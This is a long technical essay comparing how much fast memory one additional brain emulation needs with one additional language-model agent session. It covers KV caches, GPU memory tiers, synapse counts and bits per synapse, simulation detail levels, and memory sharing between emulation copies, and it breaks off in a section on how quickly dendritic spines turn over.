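# The memory cost of one more digital mind: brain emulations and language-model agents compared

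## What does the hardware have to hold for one more copy?

A digital mind is a computer system that takes in information, remembers, reasons and acts, whether or not it is conscious. Most writing on the subject deals with two kinds. A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A language-model agent is a session of a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works through a task in many steps, calling on other software. Companies run agents every day, but nobody has emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts that achievement "likely a few decades away".

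Brain emulations and language-model agents are both software, so an operator could copy either one. But a copy runs only while its data are in memory that a processor can reach quickly, and one more emulation needs far more of that memory than one more agent. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a count of 170 trillion synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells influence one another, in a human brain. At one byte per synapse, one emulation takes up 170 terabytes (TB). Denneman's figures in *Durable Agentic AI Sessions in GPU Memory* imply that one more agent, working from a text as long as a novel, adds about 3.5 gigabytes (GB).

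That is a ratio of nearly 49,000 to one. Later sections derive both numbers, and both could change substantially. A full description of a synapse could take about 100 bits, according to the LessWrong essay, which would bring the emulation to about 2,000 TB. Some language models need several times more memory for the same text.

### What each copy consists of

An emulation needs the wiring of a particular brain, including the properties of every connection, and the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. The rules are compact, and emulations of different people could presumably share them. Most of the data is synaptic state, meaning the stored strength, type and recent activity of each connection. These values change as the brain learns, so each running emulation has to store its own.

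*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates the memory needed to hold the changing variables of neurons and synapses while a simulation runs. In a scenario of moderate complexity, which treats each neuron as five electrical compartments, it estimates that a mouse brain needs a fairly small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI). A human brain needs a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the huge data centre of the AI company xAI. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the post that announced the survey, memory capacity is now a primary hardware bottleneck for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain. Some existing simulations approach the size of a human brain, but they use simplified biophysics and do not reproduce any particular person's brain.

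A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the sequence so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. The weights normally stay the same, so thousands of sessions can use one stored set at once. Sessions differ in their context, which is the text so far, including the user's instructions, results from other software and the model's own earlier output.

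A hundred thousand tokens of English text take up only perhaps 400 kilobytes. The 3.5 GB come from intermediate results that the software keeps to avoid recomputing them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains the mechanism. For each token, parts of the model called attention heads compute a key, which indexes the kind of information present, and a value, which holds the information itself. When a later token arrives, the model computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and combines the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache, or KV cache, which grows with every token by an amount that depends on the model's design.

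A GPU works on a session in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole existing context and builds the cache. In decode, it produces new tokens one after another, each depending on the one before. Agents rely heavily on prefill because the agent software sends the full history of the task back to the model at every step. As Denneman points out, a server that has discarded the cache has to process the entire history again each time. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the cache, but while it is in GPU memory it takes up room that another copy could use.

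### The memory ladder

Computers use several tiers of memory because faster memory is more expensive and holds less. The fastest tier is on the processor chip itself. NVIDIA, which designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres, puts 256 kilobytes of "tensor memory" in each of the 160 processing units of its Blackwell Ultra chip, about 40 megabytes in all (caches and registers add some more). The next tier is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. Then comes ordinary DRAM, a server's main memory, which is attached to its central processor. The slowest tier is flash, the storage in solid-state drives.

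| Rung | Current example | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | Tensor memory, Blackwell Ultra GPU | about 40 MB | faster than HBM |
| HBM | Blackwell Ultra GPU | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| HBM | Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Ordinary DRAM | Vera CPU | 1.5 TB | 1.2 TB/s |
| Flash | Solid-state drive in a GPU server | terabytes per drive | below 128 GB/s |

For Rubin, the successor to Blackwell Ultra, 19.2 TB/s is a safer memory bandwidth figure to calculate with than the widely circulated 22 TB/s. NVIDIA's technical article on the chip gives 22 TB/s as the peak, but Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that NVIDIA changed its product pages and the datasheet to 19.2 TB/s in September 2026, without an announcement, and left the capacity at 288 GB. Nexithon's piece is a company blog post, but the hardware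 press also noticed a cut, including Schilling (2026) in *Für Vera Rubin*.

The DRAM figures come from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Gezegenin en güçlü AI platformu*, which also gives totals for a full rack of 72 Rubin GPUs: 20.7 TB of HBM and 54 TB of DRAM. For flash, the useful figure is connection speed. When a drive's data reach the GPU over the standard PCIe link, they travel at 128 GB/s at most in one direction, and a single drive delivers far less. Despite this low speed, the Rubin platform includes a unit with a built-in drive for storing KV caches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*.

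An emulation at 170 TB would fill the HBM of 591 GPUs, or a little over eight of those racks. Even if the operator also used all the DRAM, the emulation would need more than two racks. The agent's 3.5 GB takes up about one eightieth of the HBM on a single GPU. Neither copy fits in the 40 MB of memory on the chip itself, which would hold the agent's cache for only about 1,100 tokens, or about two pages of text.

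### Fixed cost and marginal cost

One inequality covers both cases:

copies ≤ (M − W) / S

M is the memory available, W is the memory taken up by the weights that all copies share, and S is the per-copy state, the memory that belongs to one copy alone. The hardware has to hold W only once, however many copies run, and each additional copy adds S.

Denneman's worked example fits the formula. He runs GPT-oss 120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released for anyone to use, on an NVIDIA H100, an older GPU with 80 GB of memory. The weights occupy roughly 60 GB. An agent that analyses the use of a computing cluster, checks a budget and files a purchase request in ten steps ends with a cache of 854 MB, so the remaining 20 GB can hold 23 such agents. The first agent needs nearly 61 GB, including the weights, and each additional agent needs less than 1 GB. If the operator joins two H100s and spreads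 a single set of weights across them, the limit rises from 23 agents to 117. Doubling the hardware allows five times as many agents because the weights are stored only once, which leaves all the added memory for caches.

For emulations, W is close to zero because the shared rules and simulation software are tiny beside the synaptic state. The formula therefore reduces to M / S, and doubling the memory only doubles the number of emulations. Scanning the brain and working out how its neurons behave is one-off work, but it doesn't reduce the 170 TB that the next emulation occupies. Copies of the same person's brain might share some storage, at least at first, and that possibility needs separate treatment.

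The inequality needs two refinements to be more accurate for agents. The first is that S is not constant. An agent's context grows unevenly as it works. A database query that returns 500 tokens one day may return 8,000 the next, and reasoning models write long chains of intermediate thought that the user never sees. The caches of all running agents, whatever their sizes, must therefore add up to no more than M − W. Denneman compares the operator's task to packing bins with objects of unpredictable size. An operator who fills the memory at the start of the day will run out as the agents' contexts grow.

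The limit also depends on how many sets of weights are loaded. Each group of GPUs that work together needs its own set, and a large service runs many such groups. With r sets loaded, the limit becomes (M − rW) / S. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, notes that companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each instance needs only a few dozen to run. An instance here is one loaded set of weights, shared by many sessions. Memory big enough for a single emulation would hold more than 48,000 of the 3.5 GB agents alongside one set of GPT-oss weights. Even with a separate set on every one of the 591 GPUs, it would still hold about 38,000.

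Sharing explains only part of the gap. If every agent needed its own copy of the 60 GB weights, each would take 63.5 GB, and the emulation would still be about 2,700 times larger. Sharing cuts the memory for each extra agent by a factor of 18 for this model, and the rest of the gap comes from the brain's very large number of synapses. Sharing matters more for bigger models. With a terabyte of weights and the same cache, it would cut the memory for each extra agent by a factor of nearly 290.

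### How often a chip can read its own memory

A copy that fits in memory may still run too slowly to be useful, because a processor has to fetch each number before calculating with it, and HBM bandwidth is limited. A chip's bandwidth-to-capacity ratio is the number of times a second it can read its entire memory. For Blackwell Ultra, the ratio is 8 TB/s over 288 GB, or about 28. For Rubin, it is 67 at the revised speed (it would have been 76 at the original 22 TB/s). The Vera CPU's ordinary DRAM can be read in full less than once a second.

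The ratio of memory bandwidth to capacity does not always improve from one generation to the next. The H100 can read all 80 GB of its memory about 42 times a second, and the first Blackwell chip can read its 192 GB at about the same rate. Blackwell Ultra fell to 28 times a second because NVIDIA raised the capacity by half without raising the bandwidth. That chip can hold more copies, but copies that fill all of its memory run more slowly.

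For agents, the ratio limits decoding speed. To produce one token, the GPU must read the weights and that session's whole cache. Operators process many sessions together so that one read of the weights serves them all, but each cache is useful only to its own session. If weights and caches fill the memory, the GPU has to read all of it to give every agent one more token. Each agent can then get at most 28 tokens a second on a Blackwell Ultra and 67 on a Rubin. Real speeds are lower because no program reaches the peak bandwidth. Some model designs avoid part of the limit by reading only a fraction of their weights or cache for each token.

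The same ceiling limits an emulation more severely. If an emulation advances in one-millisecond steps and reads every synapse at every step, a simulated second takes a thousand full reads, so 591 full Blackwell Ultra GPUs would need at least 36 seconds for it. To run at the speed of a living brain, the operator would have to spread the same 170 TB over about 21,000 GPUs and leave most of each one's memory empty. This is a severe assumption, because a simulator that reads only the synapses of neurons that have just fired moves far less data. Still, the example shows that capacity alone can understate the hardware needed by a large factor, even before counting traffic between the chips.

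### What counts as one

Counting copies requires a unit, and philosophers do not agree on one for language models. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin set out the reasons for choosing the thread over the model or the hardware. The model is an abstract object, stays the same while a conversation moves on, and behaves too differently across contexts to have a single character. A piece of hardware does not fit either, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one GPU handles many conversations at once. They report that Jonathan Birch rejects the thread as well. He finds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass through the model to the next, which he considers too little to make a lasting person,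 and he calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers a GPU cluster that interweaves the computations of many chats. If such computations would give rise to consciousness when run in isolation, the cluster might contain many minds or at most one. He finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

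Beckmann and Butlin base their reply to Birch on the KV cache, which is what S measures for an agent. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 streams of information from earlier positions, which they consider a much richer link than the transcript. This persuades them that the model as it runs in one conversation is a stronger candidate than either the bare model or the thread, though they also take seriously two views that bring in the persona a model adopts. Birch could answer that the text and the weights already determine what the cache contains, since a server can delete the cache and rebuild it from the transcript, as Denneman describes. It is hard to say whether a link that a server can discard and recompute can hold a mind together.

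From here on, a copy means one separately running emulation, or one separately running session of a language model with its own context. Counting copies this way does not assume that any of them is conscious. People disagree about whether a data centre running ten thousand sessions on one set of weights contains ten thousand minds, one, or none that lasts longer than a single token, but it needs the same amount of memory in every case.

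## How much memory does one running brain emulation need?

The estimate of 170 TB for one emulation is a simple product:

memory = number of synapses × bytes per synapse

The neurons add little memory, at least in simple models. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, or one for every 2,000 synapses. If a model divides each neuron into five compartments and stores four numbers of four bytes each for every compartment, the neurons take up about 7 TB.

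Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumption of one byte per synapse. Current estimates of the number of synapses differ by at most a factor of ten, but estimates of the memory per synapse range from a fraction of a byte to 32 bytes, and are much higher for models that also track the molecules inside each cell.

### Counting the synapses

Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, so researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. Any error in that average causes a proportional error in the total. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* starts from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 or more connections each and gets about 100 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses 170 trillion, and AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain*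 gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) uses a round quadrillion (10¹⁵) for its hardware estimates. The earlier authors it lists assumed between 100 and 20,000 synapses per neuron.

The average is hard to estimate because neurons differ so much. One model in Sandberg and Bostrom's list divides a Purkinje cell, among the largest neurons in the brain, into 4,500 compartments and a granule cell into one. A count from a small tissue sample is therefore a poor guide to the whole brain. Even for an animal as small as the zebrafish larva, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found no reliable synapse count, so it leaves the larva out of its hardware estimates.

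At one byte per synapse, the AI Impacts range comes to 180–320 TB. The page's own best guess is lower, at 10–100 TB, because the journalist Forrest Wickman reported that range as the common view among computational neuroscientists. Wickman explained the view by multiplying 100 trillion synapses by one byte each, so the lower guess isn't independent evidence, and an estimate based on a better synapse count should replace it. The calculations below use 170 trillion synapses. With the quadrillion figure, the results would be about six times as large.

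### How many bits one synapse can store

Thomas Bartol and colleagues at the Salk Institute made the best-known measurement of a synapse's capacity in 2015. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, and measured its dendritic spines, the small knobs on a receiving neuron where many synapses sit. Spine size is a good indicator of a synapse's strength. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Holler and colleagues later supported this link in mice by recording from synapses and then imaging them.

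In a few places the same nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so learning should have made them equally strong, and any remaining difference shows how imprecise the brain is. The paired spines were nearly the same size, although spines across the block varied about sixtyfold. Bartol's team calculated that, at that precision, 26 sizes could be distinguished within that range. The base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7, so one synapse can store about 4.7 bits.

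A later Salk study applied information theory to the same kind of data and found 24 categories of synaptic strength. A synapse that can take any of 24 values stores at most 4.58 bits. The Salk Institute's press release (2024) gives 4.1 to 4.6 bits per category, but the figure makes sense only per synapse, because a category is just one of the values a synapse can take. ZME Science's *Human brain can store 10 times more information than previously thought* gives the figure per synapse and adds that the study covers a small part of the rat brain. Nobody knows how far the result carries over to human cortex.

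Theoretical estimates are lower. Sandberg and Bostrom cite models of associative memory, in which a network recalls a whole pattern from part of it. These models store slightly less than one bit per synapse, and models of Purkinje cells suggest a quarter of a bit. These estimates measure how much a network can learn and reliably recall, whereas Bartol's measures how finely the brain sets each connection. An emulation has to reproduce the settings, including those that hold no retrievable memory, so Bartol's number is the better guide.

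At 4.7 bits each, 170 trillion synapses come to 100 TB. Press reports give ten times as much. Scientific American reports a capacity of around a quadrillion bytes (1,000 TB), and ZME Science reports at least a petabyte, which is the same amount. Neither figure follows from the measurement of 4.7 bits per synapse. Scientific American's own count of 100 trillion synapses would give only 59 TB. A quadrillion *bits* would be 125 TB, much closer to the calculated total, so somebody may have confused bits with bytes.

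The figure from psychology is far smaller still. Landauer estimated in 1986 that people learn about two bits per second while awake, or some 190 megabytes over a lifetime. That may be a fair measure of what a person learns, but an emulation could not run on so little memory because it also needs the networks for vision, speech and memory itself.

### The wiring takes more room than the strengths

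An emulation has to store which neurons each synapse joins, as well as the 170 trillion synapse strengths. An artificial neural network often doesn't need a separate record of connections, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next and a weight's position in the table shows which units it connects. A brain's 86 billion neurons could form about 7 × 10²¹ one-way connections, but only roughly one in 40 million of these exists. A full table would be almost entirely zeros, so the software has to list the actual connections and give each an address.

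Giving each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits per neuron. John Fiala, a neuroscientist at the Oxford workshop, allowed generously for such labels. His estimate, as Sandberg and Bostrom record it, uses 128 bits per synapse, of which only 8 describe the synapse's state. The rest are a 48-bit label for the synapse and a 36-bit number for the neuron on each side. For 170 trillion synapses, this comes to 2,700 TB.

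Programmers could make the list much smaller by sorting it by sending neuron. They would then store each sending neuron's number only once for all its synapses, and a synapse's position in the list could replace its 48-bit label. Each synapse would need 37 bits for the receiving neuron and 8 for its state, for a total of about 960 TB. If the brain's wiring were random, even the most compact encoding would need about 27 bits per synapse for the wiring alone, or about 570 TB. Real neurons connect mostly to neighbours, so an encoding that exploits this could be smaller, but the processor would have to unpack it each time a neuron fired.

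*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a figure of about 100 bits per synapse, which gives roughly 2,000 TB. This falls between Fiala's version and the trimmed one, and is a reasonable allowance for a full description. It could be too high by a factor of about two, but it is very unlikely to be too high by a factor of twenty, which would bring the total back down to 100 TB.

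### What a simulator keeps while it runs

A synapse also has a short-term state. Rapid firing uses up a synapse's ready supply of chemical messenger, so the next signals have less effect until the supply recovers. The Tsodyks–Markram model, a standard description of this process, updates a few numbers for each synapse as signals arrive. Modeling longer-term learning requires more variables, such as the synapse's calcium level and traces of when the two neurons it connects last fired.

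An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the memory this requires. The author left the appendices mostly to the language model Claude and calls the estimates rough, but the reasoning can be checked. The appendix allows 16 bytes per synapse, enough for three four-byte variables and a four-byte address. A four-byte address can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, too few for a brain, but it works if each GPU numbers only the neurons it holds, about 4.3 million when the emulation occupies 20,000 GPUs. At 16 bytes per synapse, the total is 2,700 TB. Including the variables for long-term learning doubles this to 32 bytes per synapse and 5,400 TB.

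The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* leaves long-term learning out of its hardware estimates and notes that an emulation without it could not form new memories. Such an emulation might be enough for a short experiment, but one that has to work for a day and remember the morning in the afternoon needs the extra variables for long-term learning.

Storing most numbers in two bytes instead of four reduces the essay's larger total to about 3,500 TB, or 4,500 TB if the learning variables need full precision. Synaptic strengths vary widely, so the software could also delete the weakest 50 to 90 percent of synapses. The essay's central estimate of about 2,000 TB assumes a moderate amount of this pruning. Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed brain simulation, and it would probably remove some weak synapses that later learning would have strengthened.

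Running an emulation more slowly doesn't reduce the memory it needs. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running at twice the speed needs about twice the computing power but the same memory. An operator can therefore make up for a shortage of processors by accepting a slower emulation, but an operator without enough memory has to move part of the emulation somewhere else to run it at all.

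### If synapses are not detailed enough

All these figures assume that a model can treat a synapse as a few numbers and ignore the chemistry underneath. This assumption depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, the larger behaviour of the brain stops depending on the exact behaviour of the smaller parts. Nobody knows where that level is, or whether it exists. Their roadmap adapts a set of levels of detail from Fiala and estimates the memory needed for each, using a quadrillion synapses at the level of the spiking network.

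| Level | What the model tracks | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 TB |
| 4. Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 TB |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of each neuron | 10,000 TB |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each part | 1 million TB |
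| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10 million TB |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of those proteins | 100 million TB |
| 9. Distribution | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 1 billion TB |
| 10. Single molecules | Type, position and velocity of 10²⁵ molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ TB |

Level 4 uses eight bytes per synapse, four for the address and four for the state. With 170 trillion synapses instead of a quadrillion, level 4 would need about 1,400 TB. Level 3 needs much less memory because it replaces individual neurons with 100 million groups, but Fiala thought that capturing a particular person's brain would require at least level 4.

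From level 5 onward, the number of synapses no longer determines the total memory. The 10,000 TB at level 5 comes from dividing each neuron into 10,000 compartments with ten one-byte variables each. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites the view that two to five compartments per neuron may often be enough. With five, the compartments would need only about 4 TB, and synapses would again account for most of the memory. Level 6 needs 100 times as much memory as level 5 because it tracks 100 substances in even more compartments.

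The 2025 survey also quotes a range of storage estimates from the roadmap, the highest of which is 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. That figure looks like a misprint in the roadmap. The entry describes 100 billion neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 one-byte values per compartment, which comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 TB. This is close to the roadmap's own figure for level 5 and smaller than the quoted one by a factor of 100 billion.

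In an informal 2007 poll of a small group at the Oxford workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9, even if mature ones could manage with level 4 or 5. These answers span a wide range, and an emulation at level 6 would need 500 times as much memory as the 2,000 TB estimate.

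Some evidence suggests that an emulation must include molecular detail, though not necessarily a separate record of it for every synapse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that antidepressants, lack of sleep and a change of a single amino acid in one enzyme all alter how people think or learn, so the rules of learning depend on molecular detail. But a person's version of an enzyme is the same throughout the brain, and a drug reaches whole regions at once, so the software could store such details once per brain, region or cell type. The memory needed rises steeply only if the chemistry inside each compartment has its own history that affects behaviour. Experiments on small animals with complete wiring maps could settle this, since researchers can emulate the same brain at several levels of detail and see where the results diverge.

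### What large simulations have needed

Programmers have run large networks of simulated neurons for two decades, and the machines they used provide a check on estimates of bytes per synapse. The figures for the 2005 and 2007 runs come from Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1 quadrillion, not stored | 27 processors | 49 days |
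| Frye and colleagues, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 processors, about 1 TB of memory | 10 seconds |
| NEST on the K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors, about 1,000 TB of memory | 40 minutes |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 48 trillion | about 14,000 GPUs | 2 minutes |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Japan's Fugaku supercomputer | about half a minute |

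Frye and colleagues simulated synapses that could learn from the timing of signals. If their network filled the machine's memory, each synapse took up about 21 bytes, including its share of everything else stored there. NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of simple neurons, allotted 24 bytes to each synapse in its 2013 run on the Japanese K computer. Johansson and Lansner, also in Sandberg and Bostrom's list, used a simpler model of the cortex and fitted 200 billion connections into about 2 TB, or 10 bytes each. At these densities, 170 trillion synapses would need between 1,700 and 4,100 TB. This range agrees well with the estimates from first principles and suggests that an emulation run on current software would need more than 100 or 170 TB.

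In 2003 a project called Ccortex announced a network of 20 trillion synapses on a cluster with 1 TB of memory. The claim is doubtful, because dividing the memory by the number of synapses leaves less than half a bit for each. Sandberg and Bostrom mark the performance as undocumented.

Izhikevich simulated a network of a quadrillion synapses on 27 ordinary processors without storing the connections, which would have filled 1,000 TB even at one byte each. The connections were random, so his program could regenerate them whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of activity this way took 49 days. The method works only for wiring that a short formula can reproduce, and a real person's wiring has been shaped by a lifetime of growth and learning. An emulation of a particular person therefore has to store that person's wiring, while a generic brain could need much less memory.

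The later runs did not model a particular human brain either. Lu and colleagues simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but the neurons were simplified and had just over a quarter of the synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) still cites this run as its example of the largest existing simulations. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, a joint project of the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers, modeled the biophysics of each neuron in much more detail. It covered only the cortex, and the human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses as the simulation.

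A much smaller model comes closest to a real animal's wiring. Shiu and colleagues built it from a map of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. At 16 bytes per synapse, it would need less than 1 GB. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. The model has one fitted parameter, which scales the strength of all synapses. It leaves out most effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave) and the direct electrical links between cells, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. Its success suggests that wiring and simple neurons can explain a good deal of simple behaviour, but it provides much less evidence about whether 16 bytes per synapse would be enough for a person, who has to learn and remember.

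### Why disks and working memory give different answers

For a long time, people who thought about emulation expected memory to be the easy part. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios for the arrival of the technology and found a 50 percent chance that it would come before 2064, if it ever came. The model counts only processing power because, according to a footnote, enough storage would very likely be available many years before enough processing. This was an assumption of the model, so the scenarios provide no evidence for it.

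It was a sensible reading of the earlier roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom projected that $1 million would buy the memory for a level 5 emulation by 2019, but the processing power no earlier than 2033, or 2068 on a slower trend. They assumed that an emulation would have to update most of its variables at every time step, which would keep the processors constantly busy.

Since then, processors have improved much faster than memory. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* compares Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, and finds about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. Programmers have also found a way to avoid the constant updating. Neurons in the cortex fire at most a few times a second, so little happens at a synapse between signals. Event-driven software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating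 in one step how far its variables have drifted since the last update. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, event-driven updating and the shorter numbers reduce the processing for one real-time emulation from about 450,000 H100 GPUs to about 5,000. Synapses still have to stay in memory while they wait for a signal, which takes about 40,000 H100s without pruning or 20,000 with it.

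El Capitan provides a test of Sandberg's 2014 assumption. It performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the 10¹⁸ that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for level 4, but its 5,400 TB of HBM fall short of the 8,000 TB they estimated for the same level. The level 4 requirement for processing power was therefore met before the one for memory. At level 5, the machine has about half the memory it would need and less than a five-thousandth of the processing power, so Sandberg's assumption still holds there. His model assumed about that level of detail, which makes the footnote more defensible than today's debate about memory suggests.

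The word "storage" also covers very different equipment. Disk is good enough for keeping a record of a brain, and data centres routinely buy a few thousand terabytes of it. The raw images from a human brain scan would take up about a billion terabytes, but an emulation doesn't need them once software has extracted the wiring. An archived file could also be smaller than the running emulation, because the operator can compress it tightly when it doesn't have to be read quickly.

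A running emulation needs quick access to data scattered across memory. If each of the 170 trillion synapses receives one signal a second and each signal moves 64 bytes between memory and processor, as the essay estimates, the traffic comes to about 11,000 TB per second. Carrying that traffic between drives and processors would take about 85,000 links of 128 GB per second, all running at full speed, which is unrealistic when the data are spread out in tiny pieces. The drives could easily hold the emulation, but it would run extremely slowly.

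Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this difficulty. In their data, the amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access time took 18.9 years to improve tenfold. The gap was wider for disks, at 3.5 years against 29.3. They concluded that instead of a few very powerful processors, emulations might need many processors that each have their own memory, which is roughly how GPU clusters are built.

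HBM is just about fast enough for this traffic. About 6,900 Blackwell Ultra GPUs could hold a 2,000 TB emulation, and their combined peak bandwidth is 55,000 TB per second. By the essay's estimate, scattered reads would achieve 10 to 30 percent of that peak, so the cluster would deliver 5,500 to 17,000 TB per second, and the emulation needs 11,000. The 591 GPUs that could hold a 170 TB emulation have less than a tenth of the larger cluster's bandwidth. Even with event-driven software, the smaller emulation would need thousands of GPUs to run at the speed of a living brain, unless each signal moved fewer bytes.

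### Three sizes to calculate with

No single number can represent all this, so the table gives low, middle and high estimates, each for 170 trillion synapses. The low and middle estimates leave out the wiring. They would suffice only if the emulation could get its wiring from elsewhere, such as a record shared by several copies of the same brain, so they are best read as optimistic. The high estimate is the closest to what present simulators use, but it is not a maximum. An unpruned emulation that learns could need 5,400 TB, and one at the metabolome level would need a million TB.

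| Estimate | Memory per synapse | Total | Blackwell Ultra GPUs to hold it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.7 bits | 100 TB | about 350 | Strengths, at the precision Bartol's team measured |
| Middle | 1 byte | 170 TB | 591 | Strengths, with a few bits to spare |
| High | about 100 bits | 2,000 TB | about 6,900 | Strengths, wiring and some recent activity |

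## Can copies of the same emulation share memory or computation?

An emulation and its copy hold exactly the same data at the moment of copying. Operating systems already save memory in this situation with ordinary programs. When a program on a Unix computer duplicates itself, both versions read the same stored data, and the system copies a block of memory only when one of them changes something in it. With this method, called copy-on-write, a second emulation would need almost no extra memory at first, but would need more as the two diverged.

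Two copies running on deterministic software with identical input would never diverge. One computation could then serve both, but the second copy would do nothing that the first didn't. If one copy hears a different word, some of its neurons fire at different times. Each neuron connects to about 2,000 others, so in principle the change can reach any part of the brain within about four connections.

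### The first few seconds

A synapse's short-term state changes with every signal it receives. If all neurons fired at random once a second on average, 63 percent of synapses would receive a signal within one second and 95 percent within three. Simple copy-on-write would therefore lose most of its memory saving within seconds, although synapses from the least active neurons would stay shared for longer.

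The layout of the data could make this worse. Operating systems commonly manage memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes, enough for about 400 synapses at ten bytes each. If those synapses come from 400 different neurons, one of the neurons fires every 2.5 milliseconds on average. The system then duplicates the whole block, including the unchanged wiring. To share anything for longer, programmers would have to keep the wiring and the changing values in separate blocks.

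They could also avoid storing most of the short-term state. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, a synapse's supply of chemical messenger depends only on when the sending neuron fired. Software could keep the last ten firing times of each neuron, at four bytes each, and recalculate the supply when the neuron next fires. That works out to about 3.4 TB for the whole brain, compared with 1,360 TB for storing two four-byte numbers at every synapse, but each signal would require more calculation.

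### What shared wiring saves

Suppose each synapse needs 8 bytes for wiring and 2 bytes for values that change. The first emulation then takes up 1,700 TB, of which 1,360 TB is wiring. If a second copy uses the same wiring, it adds only 340 TB, a fifth as much. For n copies, the total is:

memory = 1,360 TB + n × 340 TB

Ten copies would need 4,760 TB instead of 17,000 TB. These totals are for an invented layout, and the saving depends heavily on how many bytes each part takes up. The next table repeats the calculation for the layouts from the previous section.

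| Layout | Wiring per synapse | Changing values per synapse | First copy | Each further copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala's generous labels | 15 bytes | 1 byte | 2,700 TB | 170 TB (6%) |
| List sorted by sending neuron | 37 bits | 8 bits | 960 TB | 170 TB (18%) |
| Worked example | 8 bytes | 2 bytes | 1,700 TB | 340 TB (20%) |
| Simulator with short-term state | 4 bytes | 12 bytes | 2,700 TB | 2,000 TB (75%) |
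| The same with long-term learning | 4 bytes | 28 bytes | 5,400 TB | 4,800 TB (88%) |

In the two most detailed layouts, the changing values take up most of the memory, so sharing would save little unless programmers first found a compact way to store those values.

Copies that share wiring also have to run on the same chips, because reading it from another GPU would be too slow. In the worked example, ten copies would fill about 16,500 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Each GPU would hold 82 GB of wiring for one small part of the brain, plus each copy's values for that part, at about 21 GB per copy. An operator could not move one copy to another data centre without duplicating all the wiring there.

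### How fast living brains rewire

Shared wiring would eventually become inaccurate, because brains keep forming and losing synapses. Researchers measure this turnover by making a few neurons fluoresce and repeatedly photographing the same branches through a window in the skull. They count dendritic spines as a stand-in for synapses.

The best evidence for a brain like ours comes from four macaques aged 3 to 17, which Chen, Qi and colleagues (2022) followed in *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex*. Over seven days, 6.0 percent of the spines disappeared and 6.6 percent were new. After two weeks, 85 percent of the original spines were still there. In a 13-year-old animal, 87 percent of the existing spines lasted four months.

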